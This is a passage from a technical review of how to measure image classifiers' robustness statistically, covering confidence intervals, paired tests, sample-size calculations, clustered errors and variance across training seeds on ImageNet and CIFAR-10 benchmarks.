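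Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models aren't more robust than ordinary classifiers once their training data are taken into account. This fits Fang and colleagues' explanation, since both attribute CLIP's advantage to its data. They differ on whether to call that advantage robustness, and the same question arises for the web-trained models that beat the ImageNet line in Guo's study. The plane is more informative for judging how a model will handle pictures unlike any it has seen.

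The plane also requires a test set drawn from each model's training data, which outsiders can't make for private collections such as OpenAI's. For LAION and YFCC, Shi and colleagues had to label the images automatically by matching captions with class names, so some labels are probably wrong.

### When better models do worse

On some data, the models with higher standard accuracy do worse under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify one way this can happen. It requires wrong labels in the training data, a network that memorises them, and features that are irrelevant or only coincidentally linked to the class.

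They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region correlated with the label, and gave each training image a wrong label with a probability of 50%. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher standard accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test set. With correct labels, the correlation between the two accuracies was positive. It was also positive, but weaker, when the labels were noisy and the networks had not memorised them all, for example because training stopped early.

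A network can't learn a wrong label from the object in the picture, so it has to use some irrelevant detail. This does little harm while such details stay the same, but a shift may change them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses k irrelevant features with weights between m and M in size, and the shift pushes its score towards the wrong class by an average of at least h per unit of weight. Let C be the highest score it gives to any picture on the correct side, and σ a measure of how much the shift varies. If C is below k·m·h, the chance that the shift turns a correct answer into a wrong one is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

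Γ = k · (m·h − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

The more irrelevant features the classifier uses, the closer this chance gets to certainty. More training data can increase it further, because it also adds wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised standard accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift.

The proof assumes that the shift pushes against the classifier's weights, which a random shift would not reliably do. The satellite experiment also used far more wrong labels than the roughly 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation images. So the result doesn't cast doubt on the lines that researchers have measured for ImageNet models. But it is a reason to check for a line on each new task, especially when the labels come from the web and the network is large enough to memorise them.

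## What a test set of 1,000 to 7,500 images can show

Many claims about robustness depend on differences of a few percentage points. One point corresponds to 300 images on ImageNet-R, 75 on ImageNet-A, and only 10 on Real Blurry Images, the 1,000-image collection that *The Many Faces of Robustness* uses to argue that ImageNet-C tracks real blur. A different set of 1,000 photographs collected in the same way would have given every classifier a slightly different score.

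We can calculate the likely size of this sampling error if we treat the classifiers as fixed and ignore the small differences between training runs. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so the choice of images is then the only source of chance. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests language models on a Spanish medical exam, interprets its error bars the same way, as showing how much a score would change if the exam had asked different questions.

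### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose the test images are a random draw from a very large collection, and the classifier would get a share p of that collection right. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls such a collection a super-population. Score each image 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is p, and its variance is

p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p).

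If the images are independent, their variances add up, so the number of right answers among n images has variance n · p(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Because p is unknown, researchers use the measured accuracy to estimate the standard error. With many images, the measured accuracy follows a bell curve around p and lies within 1.96 standard errors of p 95% of the time. The table shows how far a 95% interval extends on either side of the measured accuracy, in percentage points.

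| Images | Example | At 50% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Real Blurry Images | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | CIFAR-10.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 7,500 | ImageNet-A | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | ImageNetV2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 30,000 | ImageNet-R | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50,000 | ImageNet validation set | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Because of the square root, halving an interval takes four times as many images.

The formula fails when a classifier gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. If it gets all 50 test images of a class right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its accuracy on that class is certain to be 100%. If it gets 1 of 200 images right, the interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, although accuracy can't be negative.

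The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy, not from the measured one. If a is the measured accuracy, the interval contains every p for which

|a − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100% for 50 right answers out of 50, and from 0.1% to 2.8% for 1 out of 200. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson intervals because exact ones tend to be wider than necessary. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

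The choice of interval matters less on larger test sets, even at very low accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 163 ImageNet-A photographs correctly, an accuracy of 2.17%. The ordinary interval runs from 1.84% to 2.50%, and the Wilson interval from 1.86% to 2.53%. Taori and colleagues used exact intervals at the stricter 99.5% level for their 204 models. Their smallest test set has 1,109 video frames, so at 50% accuracy the interval extends about 4 points either way.

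### Two classifiers on the same images

Classifiers tend to make errors on the same images. If classifiers A and B are tested on the same 2,000 images, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels out of the difference between them.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,360 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 540 |

A gets 71% right and B 70%. Score each image +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in accuracy, δ, which is 1 point. Let d be the share of images on which just one of the two is right, here 5%. The variance of the scores is d − δ², so

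paired SE = √((d − δ²) / n) = √((0.05 − 0.0001) / 2,000) ≈ 0.5 points.

If A and B had each classified a separate sample of 2,000 images, their variances would add up:

unpaired SE = √((0.71 · 0.29 + 0.70 · 0.30) / 2,000) ≈ 1.4 points.

The 95% interval for A's lead therefore runs from about 0 to 2 points with pairing, and from −1.8 to 3.8 without it. Pairing only requires a record of which images each classifier got right.

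McNemar's test uses the same counts. The 1,900 images on which A and B are both right or both wrong say nothing about which is better, so the test ignores them. If the two were equally accurate, each of the other 100 images would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test, which *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) writes out, calculates how often 100 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. The answer is 5.7%. With b and c for the two counts, a common approximation is

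(b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 100 = 4,

which chance alone would reach 4.6% of the time. The two results fall on either side of the conventional 5% threshold, so A's lead is a borderline case. *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 answers are in dispute, and otherwise the approximation with a small correction. In this example, the correction also brings the result to 5.7%.

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the test to a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that classify images of gastrointestinal diseases. Of 400 test images, the ResNet-50 got 375 right and the transformer 369. The published test statistic implies that only 16 images were classified correctly by one model and incorrectly by the other, and the ResNet-50 was right on 11 of them. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur 21% of the time, so the test gives little reason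 to prefer either model.

### Real Blurry Images

*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduces Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, found by searching Flickr for a class name plus the word "blurry". The table shows error rates from the paper's supplement, next to the average error on the four kinds of artificial blur in ImageNet-C.

| Network | Artificial blur | Real blur | Gain on real blur, in points |
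|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% | |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 59% | 54.8% | 3.9 |
| with self-attention (CBAM) | 62% | 56.5% | 2.2 |
| with adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% | −12.9 |
| with speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 1.8 |
| with style transfer | 61% | 56.7% | 2.0 |
| with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 4.3 |
| with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 4.5 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 7.0 |
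| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% | 4.4 |

CBAM is an add-on that helps a network relate distant parts of a picture. The supplement gives ResNet-152's average error on the four kinds of blur as 58%, but the correct average is 72% because these are corruption errors scaled by AlexNet's. The 58% fits the unscaled errors.

If we treat the scores as separate samples, a gain must be about 4.3 points to exceed sampling error. Pairing would lower this threshold, but the published error rates don't show how often two networks were right on different pictures. We can use a rule of thumb instead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's accuracy. Here that is 1.6 points, so a gain of about 3.1 points would be significant. This threshold may be too high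 for closely related image classifiers. In the example with A and B, the rule would have doubled the standard error.

DeepAugment with AugMix is clearly better than plain ResNet-50 by either standard, and adversarial training is clearly worse. ResNet-152 and DeepAugment alone narrowly pass the stricter threshold, while AugMix and ImageNet-21K pretraining pass only the paired one. The gains from self-attention, style transfer and speckle noise pass neither. Even with pairing, the 2.2-point gain from self-attention would be significant only if the two networks differed on fewer than about 13% of the images, and the 1.8-point gain from speckle noise only if they differed on fewer than about 8%.

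*The Many Faces of Robustness* points out that all eight methods that help on ImageNet-C also help on real blur. However, only about five of these gains are convincing on their own. The eight gains are also not independent evidence, because each comes from a comparison with the same ResNet-50 on the same 1,000 images. If that network happens to do unusually badly on those images, all eight methods look better than they are.

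The broader claim that errors on artificial blur track errors on real blur can hold even if some gains aren't significant. Across the ten networks, the rank correlation between the two sets of errors is about 0.94, and it is still 0.92 without the adversarially trained network. The errors on real blur range from 52% to 72%, a far wider spread than sampling error could produce. However, four networks have errors between 54.2% and 54.8%, which are too close together to rank them.

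The gains do shrink on real photographs. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 20 points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur. The method slightly raises the error on clean ImageNet photographs, from 23.9% to 24.2%, so better general accuracy doesn't explain those 7 points. AugMix gains 11 points on artificial blur and ResNet-152 gains 7, but they gain about the same on real blur. Part of AugMix's advantage may therefore be specific to ImageNet-C, as Mintun and colleagues would expect, but 1,000 images are too few to be sure.

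The evidence for blur is good, at least for the direction of large effects. It is harder to justify extending it to all of ImageNet-C, because Real Blurry Images has no images comparable to the benchmark's noise, weather and digital corruptions.

### Ten photographs on ImageNet-A

The 0.13 points that ResNet-50 gained from style transfer on ImageNet-A amount to about ten photographs, an increase from 163 right answers to 173.

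Whether a lead of ten photographs is statistically significant depends on how many right answers the two networks share. If they share about half of their right answers, one network is right and the other wrong on about 176 photographs, and the lead is only 0.75 standard errors. By McNemar's exact test, the lead is significant only if there are at most 20 such photographs, split 15 to 5. The networks would then have to share at least 158 right answers, which is very unlikely for networks trained on such different pictures.

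*The Many Faces of Robustness* even reports a difference in the other direction, with 2.0% for style transfer and 2.2% for ResNet-50.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 0.13-point gain to show that some augmentation methods hardly help on ImageNet-A, and the test set is large enough to support that conclusion. Even if we treat the scores as separate samples, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.3 to 0.6 points, so an improvement of a full point is unlikely. By contrast, the 9.24-point gain from ImageNet-21K pretraining means almost 700 more photographs classified correctly.

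### How many images a comparison needs

Researchers can calculate in advance how many images they need to detect a difference of δ between two classifiers. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if one classifier really is better by δ, the test has an 80% chance of giving a significant result.

A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences scatter around the true δ, and 80% of them exceed the value that lies 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For small differences, δ² is negligible next to d and the paired standard error is about √(d/n), so

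δ = 2.8 · √(d / n), or n = 7.84 · d / δ².

If two classifiers differ on 5% of the images, detecting a 1-point difference in accuracy takes 7.84 · 0.05 / 0.01² = 3,920 images. With the 2,000 images of the earlier example, the chance of detecting it is about one half.

The table shows the smallest difference, in points, that a test set detects with 80% power.

| Images | Just one classifier right on 5% of images | On 10% | On 20% |
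|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 7,500 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Researchers have to use earlier results to estimate d, the share of images that only one of the two networks gets right. It tends to be small for two versions of the same network and larger for networks with different designs or training data. Low scores also limit d, so if two networks each get about 2% of ImageNet-A right, d can be at most about 4%.

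Miller gives a more general formula that also covers language models, whose answers to the same question can vary. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that gives 969 questions for a difference of 3 points and a variance that corresponds to a d of about 11%. For a difference of 1 point, the same calculation would give about 8,700.

### Distorted copies of one photograph

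These formulas assume independent images, but a program can turn one photograph into many test pictures. LAION-C's 131,040 pictures come from only 4,368 photographs, with 30 copies of each. If a photograph shows a boat half hidden behind a pier, all 30 copies will probably be harder to classify than average. A classifier that gets one copy wrong is therefore more likely to get the others wrong, so each extra copy adds less information than a new photograph would.

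The solution is to count photographs. Each photograph gets one score, the share of its 30 copies that the classifier gets right, and

SE = (standard deviation of the photographs' scores) / √4,368.

If each photograph has m copies and the results on any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the one calculated as if all the images were independent. This is a simple case of a clustered standard error. At 50% accuracy, the 95% interval for LAION-C would be ±0.27 percentage points if ρ were 0 and ±1.5 points if ρ were 1.

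Real values lie in between. Miller reports clustered standard errors for MGSM, a language-model test with 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Translations of a problem are a bit like distorted copies of a photograph. The clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. With the same ρ, LAION-C's interval would extend about 0.8 points either way, three times as far as if every picture were independent.

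The correction matters most for close comparisons. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48,000 LAION-C pictures made from 1,600 photographs, and the models scored 54.1% and 50.2%. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the gap is 12 standard errors when we count pictures as independent, but only 2.2 when we count photographs. GPT-4o was probably better on this task, but this is much less certain than it would be with 48,000 independent pictures.

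To make a 3-point difference between models significant, Li and colleagues probably used the standard formula for two separate samples at 50% accuracy and 80% power:

n = 7.84 · (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.03² ≈ 4,360.

Dividing 4,360 photographs among 16 classes gives 272.5 per class, and LAION-C has 273. The calculation is cautious because all models are tested on the same photographs. If two models differ on 20% of them, the photographs for one distortion at one level are enough to detect a difference of about 1.9 points.

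The same correction applies to ImageNet-C. Its 3.75 million pictures come from 50,000 photographs, so at 50% accuracy the confidence interval may be as wide as ±0.4 points, rather than ±0.05. Photographs can also be related without being copies, for example when one Flickr user uploads several pictures of the same dog.

### Single classes and small groups

A test set large enough to compare overall accuracies may be far too small to compare classes. ImageNetV2 has ten images per class. If a classifier gets five of them right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy in that class runs from 24% to 76%. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and 25 right answers still give an interval of 37% to 63%. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* also uses 50 test images per class and warns that this is too few to detect or rule out differences between the two models in a class. Bowyer and colleagues make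 a similar point about large tests of language models, whose separate tasks are often small and need their own error bars.

Comparing classifiers on many classes also produces false alarms. If two classifiers are equally good in all 200 classes of ImageNet-A, about ten classes will still show a significant difference at the 5% level (somewhat fewer with the exact test, which is conservative when numbers are small). The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value, the probability that a difference at least that large would arise by chance, by the number of comparisons. *MRI-Eval*, for example, multiplies by nine because it compares models in nine categories. Holm's method is less strict, multiplying the smallest p-value by the full number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

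ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class, however, so no result for a single class can pass such a correction. Even if A gets all ten images of a class right and B gets none, the exact p-value is 0.002, and with 1,000 classes the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.00005. It's more useful to combine classes into a few larger groups, such as animals and vehicles, before looking at the results.

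### A narrow interval around a biased score

More images reduce sampling error but not bias in how researchers choose them. Noisy votes biased the selection of images for ImageNetV2. If Recht and colleagues had matched a million images on ten votes each, they would have measured nearly the same excessive drop in accuracy, only more precisely.

Real Blurry Images may have its own bias, because a search for "blurry" finds photographs whose owners noticed the blur and mentioned it, and probably misses many that are only slightly out of focus. The paper's description of the collection also includes no check of the labels, whereas graduate students checked those of ImageNet-R. A search for "crane blurry" could return the bird or the machine. Wrong labels would raise every network's error and probably make the differences between networks look smaller than they are.

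Error bars also can't make a comparison fair when, as with ImageNet-A, the researchers selected the pictures by one network's mistakes.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models for test results. According to Gleb's *Why AI benchmarks don't prove real world reliability*, NIST's work separates accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy across a broader population of similar tasks. We can find out which classifier gets more of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs right by counting, with no sampling error. The standard error matters for claims about other photographs, and it covers only photographs that someone might have collected in the same way.

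### Recent advice on error bars

Most recent advice on error bars is about language models, but much of it applies to image classifiers too. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced a draft guide to automated tests, with comments open until March 31, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising results beyond what a test was meant to measure. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that leaderboards without error bars can mislead, because every difference in average scores appears meaningful.

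Wang argues that error bars for single models are not enough, because they can't show how much two models' mistakes overlap, and asks leaderboard operators to publish results for every question to allow paired comparisons. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) compares two training pipelines for image classifiers on the same test set of birds. It could not use McNemar's test, which needs paired results for each image, because the earlier pipeline had saved only overall scores.

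*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for these calculations. It computes clustered standard errors and the number of test items needed for a given statistical power. When comparing several models, the library corrects for every comparison it makes.

Some papers already report their results this way. *ResVision* (2026) describes a method for resizing and inspecting pictures and compares it with an earlier one on five visual tests. With the model Kimi K3, the average gain is 6.4 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 7.7. The paper also gives the wins and losses on each test. On BabyVision, the new method wins on 97 questions and loses on 7. On MMVP, it gains 0.9 points, but 16 wins and 15 losses are no evidence that it is better on that test.

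## Repeated training runs and differences due to chance

With enough test images, McNemar's test can show that one trained network is more accurate than another. It can't show that the network's training method is better, because running the same method again with a new random seed produces a different network with a different score. To compare methods, researchers need to know how much scores vary between runs that differ only in their random seed, and whether a run that does well on one set of images would also do well on others.

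### One network trained 60,000 times

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a 9-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of four durations, changing only the seed between runs of the same duration. The table gives the durations in epochs, or passes through the training data. Networks trained for 0 epochs keep their random starting weights and perform at chance level.

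| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy, in points | Best run minus worst run, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs, the networks' average accuracy is 94.42%, but the luckiest ones score above 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average. It would be easy to mistake this gain for progress, since the two best methods were less than 1 percentage point apart for most of CIFAR-10's history.

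To test whether the high-scoring networks really were better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After short training, networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, but after 64 epochs this correlation almost disappeared. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Retraining this network many times and keeping the highest scorer therefore improves accuracy on new images by almost nothing.

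### Independent errors

Jordan's explanation is that, after long training, a network's mistakes on different images are almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one test image right, and 60.7% got another right. If the two results were independent, 0.362 · 0.607 = 22.0% of the networks would get both right. The actual share was 21.8%. Only five of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images differ from the share predicted this way by more than 2 percentage points.

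Each image therefore behaves like a biased coin that every run tosses afresh. Let e_i be the share of runs that get image i wrong. The result on that image has variance e_i(1 − e_i). If the errors are independent, these variances add up, and the variance of accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) · [e_1(1 − e_1) + … + e_n(1 − e_n)].

Suppose that every run gets the same 9,000 of 10,000 images right and the same 200 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the remaining 800 right. Average accuracy is then 94%. Only those 800 images contribute to the variance, and the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is √(800 · 0.25) / 10,000, or 0.14 percentage points.

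The usual standard error for a fixed classifier would be about 0.23 points at this accuracy. This is larger than the spread between training runs because it also includes chance differences in which images are in the test set. Across these runs, the images stay the same and only the network changes.

Why are there so many toss-ups? Jordan traces them to a property called class-wise calibration. If 30% of runs label each picture in some group "cat", then about 30% of those pictures do show cats. In a task with two classes, this determines how much scores vary by chance. Suppose a share q of runs chooses class 1 for certain pictures, and a share q of those pictures belongs to class 1. The average error on them is 2q(1 − q), while each picture's variance is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. If no run is better overall than another, the variance of accuracy is therefore

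average error / (2n).

With an error of 4% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation between runs is 0.14 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, each made by dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups, and it predicted the variance almost perfectly (r² = 0.996). The formula lets a researcher estimate the variation due to chance from a single run. With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower limit on the variance.

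### How much of the difference is real

If some runs produce networks that are better overall, their errors are no longer independent, because a better network makes fewer mistakes on many images at once. Scores then vary more than the formula predicts. Jordan uses this excess to estimate the distribution-wise variance, which is how much runs differ in accuracy on all images of a kind:

σ² = n/(n − 1) · [observed variance − (1/n²) · sum of e_i(1 − e_i)].

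After 64 epochs, the observed standard deviation is 0.149 points and the predicted one is 0.145. With 10,000 images, the factor n/(n − 1) makes no practical difference, so

σ ≈ √(0.149² − 0.145²) = √0.0012 ≈ 0.034 points.

Jordan's unrounded figures give a standard deviation of 0.033 points for real quality, so the variance between runs on the test set is about 20 times the variance in real quality. After 4 epochs, however, real differences account for most of the variance. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed one is 0.56, and the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.52.

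Networks trained for a long time aren't always this uniform. When Jordan raised the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the distribution-wise variance grew fivefold.

The estimator needs many runs because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. With ten runs, the observed standard deviation could easily be off by 25%, while 0.149 and 0.145 differ by only about 3%.

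### Runs differ more on shifted test sets

Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet with identical settings and tested them on five sets of images. Their accuracy on ImageNet's validation set averaged 71.0%.

| Test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

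On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the runs are about as uniform as on CIFAR-10. On renditions, sketches and ObjectNet's unusual scenes, some networks have higher true accuracy than others. Among 50 runs, there will on average be two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by over 1 point. With 1,000 runs, we can't reliably distinguish the two smallest figures from zero, but we can easily distinguish the other three.

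A training run that does well on one shifted test set doesn't generally do well on others. The strongest correlation is between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (r² = 0.14), which both contain many sketches. For every other pair of test sets, r² is below 0.01, so a high score on ordinary photographs doesn't help identify which runs will do well on sketches.

Jordan doesn't know why shifts have this effect but cites a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who analysed a simple linear classifier. Without pretraining, the classifier's behaviour on inputs unlike any in the training data depends more on its random starting weights, because training does little to correct the weight for a feature that never occurs in the training images.

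Even when training runs have the same true accuracy, their measured accuracy varies on a small test set. ImageNetV2 has a fifth as many images as the validation set, so independent errors alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.25 points between runs. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by more than 0.7 points about one time in 20. The choice of random seed could therefore explain the small gain in effective robustness that DeepAugment with AugMix showed on ImageNetV2 in the comparison of 204 models.

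### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already reported such differences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. A researcher can't use the test score to choose between these classifiers, so which one they get depends on chance.

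Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days, so the two versions match the early data equally well. In the standard model, however, the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%.

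In the usual account of spurious cues, the training data reward a bad rule. If that were the only cause, two networks trained with the same recipe should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on JFT-300M. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. All corruptions are at ImageNet-C's strongest level.

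| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Independent errors can't explain the result for pixelation. With 50,000 images, they produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points, and only if every image has a 50% chance of being misclassified. Nearly all of the 2.4-point standard deviation between runs must therefore come from real differences between the trained models. Two ResNet-50s trained with the same recipe will differ by almost 7 points or more on strongly pixelated images about one time in 20.

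The spread on ObjectNet is much smaller. D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread that would arise if the errors fell at random among the networks. A spread as large as the one they observed would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), whereas the spread on ImageNet's own images was consistent with chance (p = 0.2). This agrees with Jordan's results, although the networks and the statistical method were different.

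Scores on ImageNet hardly predicted which networks would handle corruptions well, and a network that was good with one corruption wasn't reliably good with others. Averages over many corruptions should therefore vary less than scores on single corruptions. If the four corruptions in the table were independent, ResNet-50's average over them would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A claim that a method helps with pixelation needs many more runs than a claim about mean corruption error.

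The BiT results show that pretraining on 300 million pictures doesn't remove the problem. They probably understate it, because all 30 copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a system for detecting eye disease. Ten copies that also differed only in fine-tuning varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

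### Lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, searched for seeds with unusually good or bad results. Among 10,000 short CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard points out that many researchers would consider this 1.82-point difference significant enough to publish. On ImageNet, accuracy across 50 runs from the same pretrained ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.10 points and a range of 0.44 points.

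The large range on CIFAR-10 can occur without any special seeds. The standard deviation was 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation typically span about 1.8 points. Picard concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread stopped shrinking once training had converged. But a stable spread can consist almost entirely of luck with particular test images, and Jordan's split-half experiment contradicts Picard's conclusion for long training on ordinary images. Some of the variation in Picard's shorter runs may still be real.

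Picard warns that chance can inflate published results. Researchers who keep adjusting a method and rerunning it also try new random seeds, so their best result is likely to be a lucky one. Conferences that favour high scores add to this effect.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommends optimising the seed like any other hyperparameter. Whether this helps depends on the task. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller version, the real differences between runs had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points, so a search for good seeds would mostly fit the validation set. For the larger version, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, so searching for a good seed was worthwhile.

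The random seed can affect one property of a network much more than another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures certified robustness, which concerns whether a program can prove that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer. The standard deviation across ten seeds was 28.8 points. The correlation between results on two sets of test data was 0.96 in one experiment and 0.46 in another, compared with 0.03 for accuracy in Jordan's work.

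### When one run is enough

Jordan suggests that a single run per setting may be sufficient if all runs have the same underlying quality. This is right for someone who just wants a good classifier for ordinary images, but it is less helpful for comparing two settings, because independent errors still make each score vary by chance. On ImageNet's validation set, the ResNet-18 runs have a standard deviation of 0.118 points, so two runs of the same setting will differ by more than 0.33 points about one time in 20. One run of each setting can therefore reveal a difference of a full point, but not one of 0.2 points.

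Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the variance of a run's score into two parts:

variance = σ² + v,

where σ² comes from real differences between runs and v from the finite test set. More test images reduce v, but only more runs reduce the contribution of σ². On ordinary photographs σ² is tiny, so a larger test set can take the place of extra runs. On shifted images it can't.

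With k runs of each setting, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of at least √(2σ²/k). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, this standard error must be no more than δ/2.8, so

k = 15.7 · σ² / δ².

The next table applies this to Jordan's standard deviations and to D'Amour and colleagues' figure for pixelation. The numbers are minimums because the calculation assumes unlimited test images.

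| Test images | Runs per setting to detect 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet-R | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| Strong pixelation (ResNet-50) | over 2,000 | about 360 | about 90 |

With the real validation set of 50,000 images, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes six runs per setting, not one. Other networks may vary more or less between runs than these. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the standard deviation from a pilot of about ten seeds, then calculating how many runs are needed.

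Extra training runs don't make the test images more representative. A single CIFAR-10 run has a standard error of about 0.23 points, including the chance variation from which images are in the test set. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would only lower this to about 0.18 points. Much of the remaining error cancels out when researchers compare two settings on the same images.

### What to vary between runs

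A training run has several random elements, and a study that repeats only some of them may miss part of the variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much variance each element caused on five tasks, including CIFAR-10. They did 200 runs for each element while holding the others fixed. The choice of training and test data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the data and the hyperparameter search each caused about as much as the starting weights.

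They recommend randomising as many of these as possible, even when researchers can't afford to repeat the hyperparameter search. This sounds as if it would make the average noisier, but it does the opposite. Runs that share a data split or other fixed choices also share the luck that comes with them. If V is the variance of one run and ρ the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

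V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV.

If the correlation between runs is ρ = 0.5, averaging any number of them still leaves at least half of the original variance. In the experiments, 100 runs that varied only the starting weights were at best as informative as two complete repetitions of the whole procedure. Runs that varied everything except the hyperparameters were as informative as 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task, and took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070.

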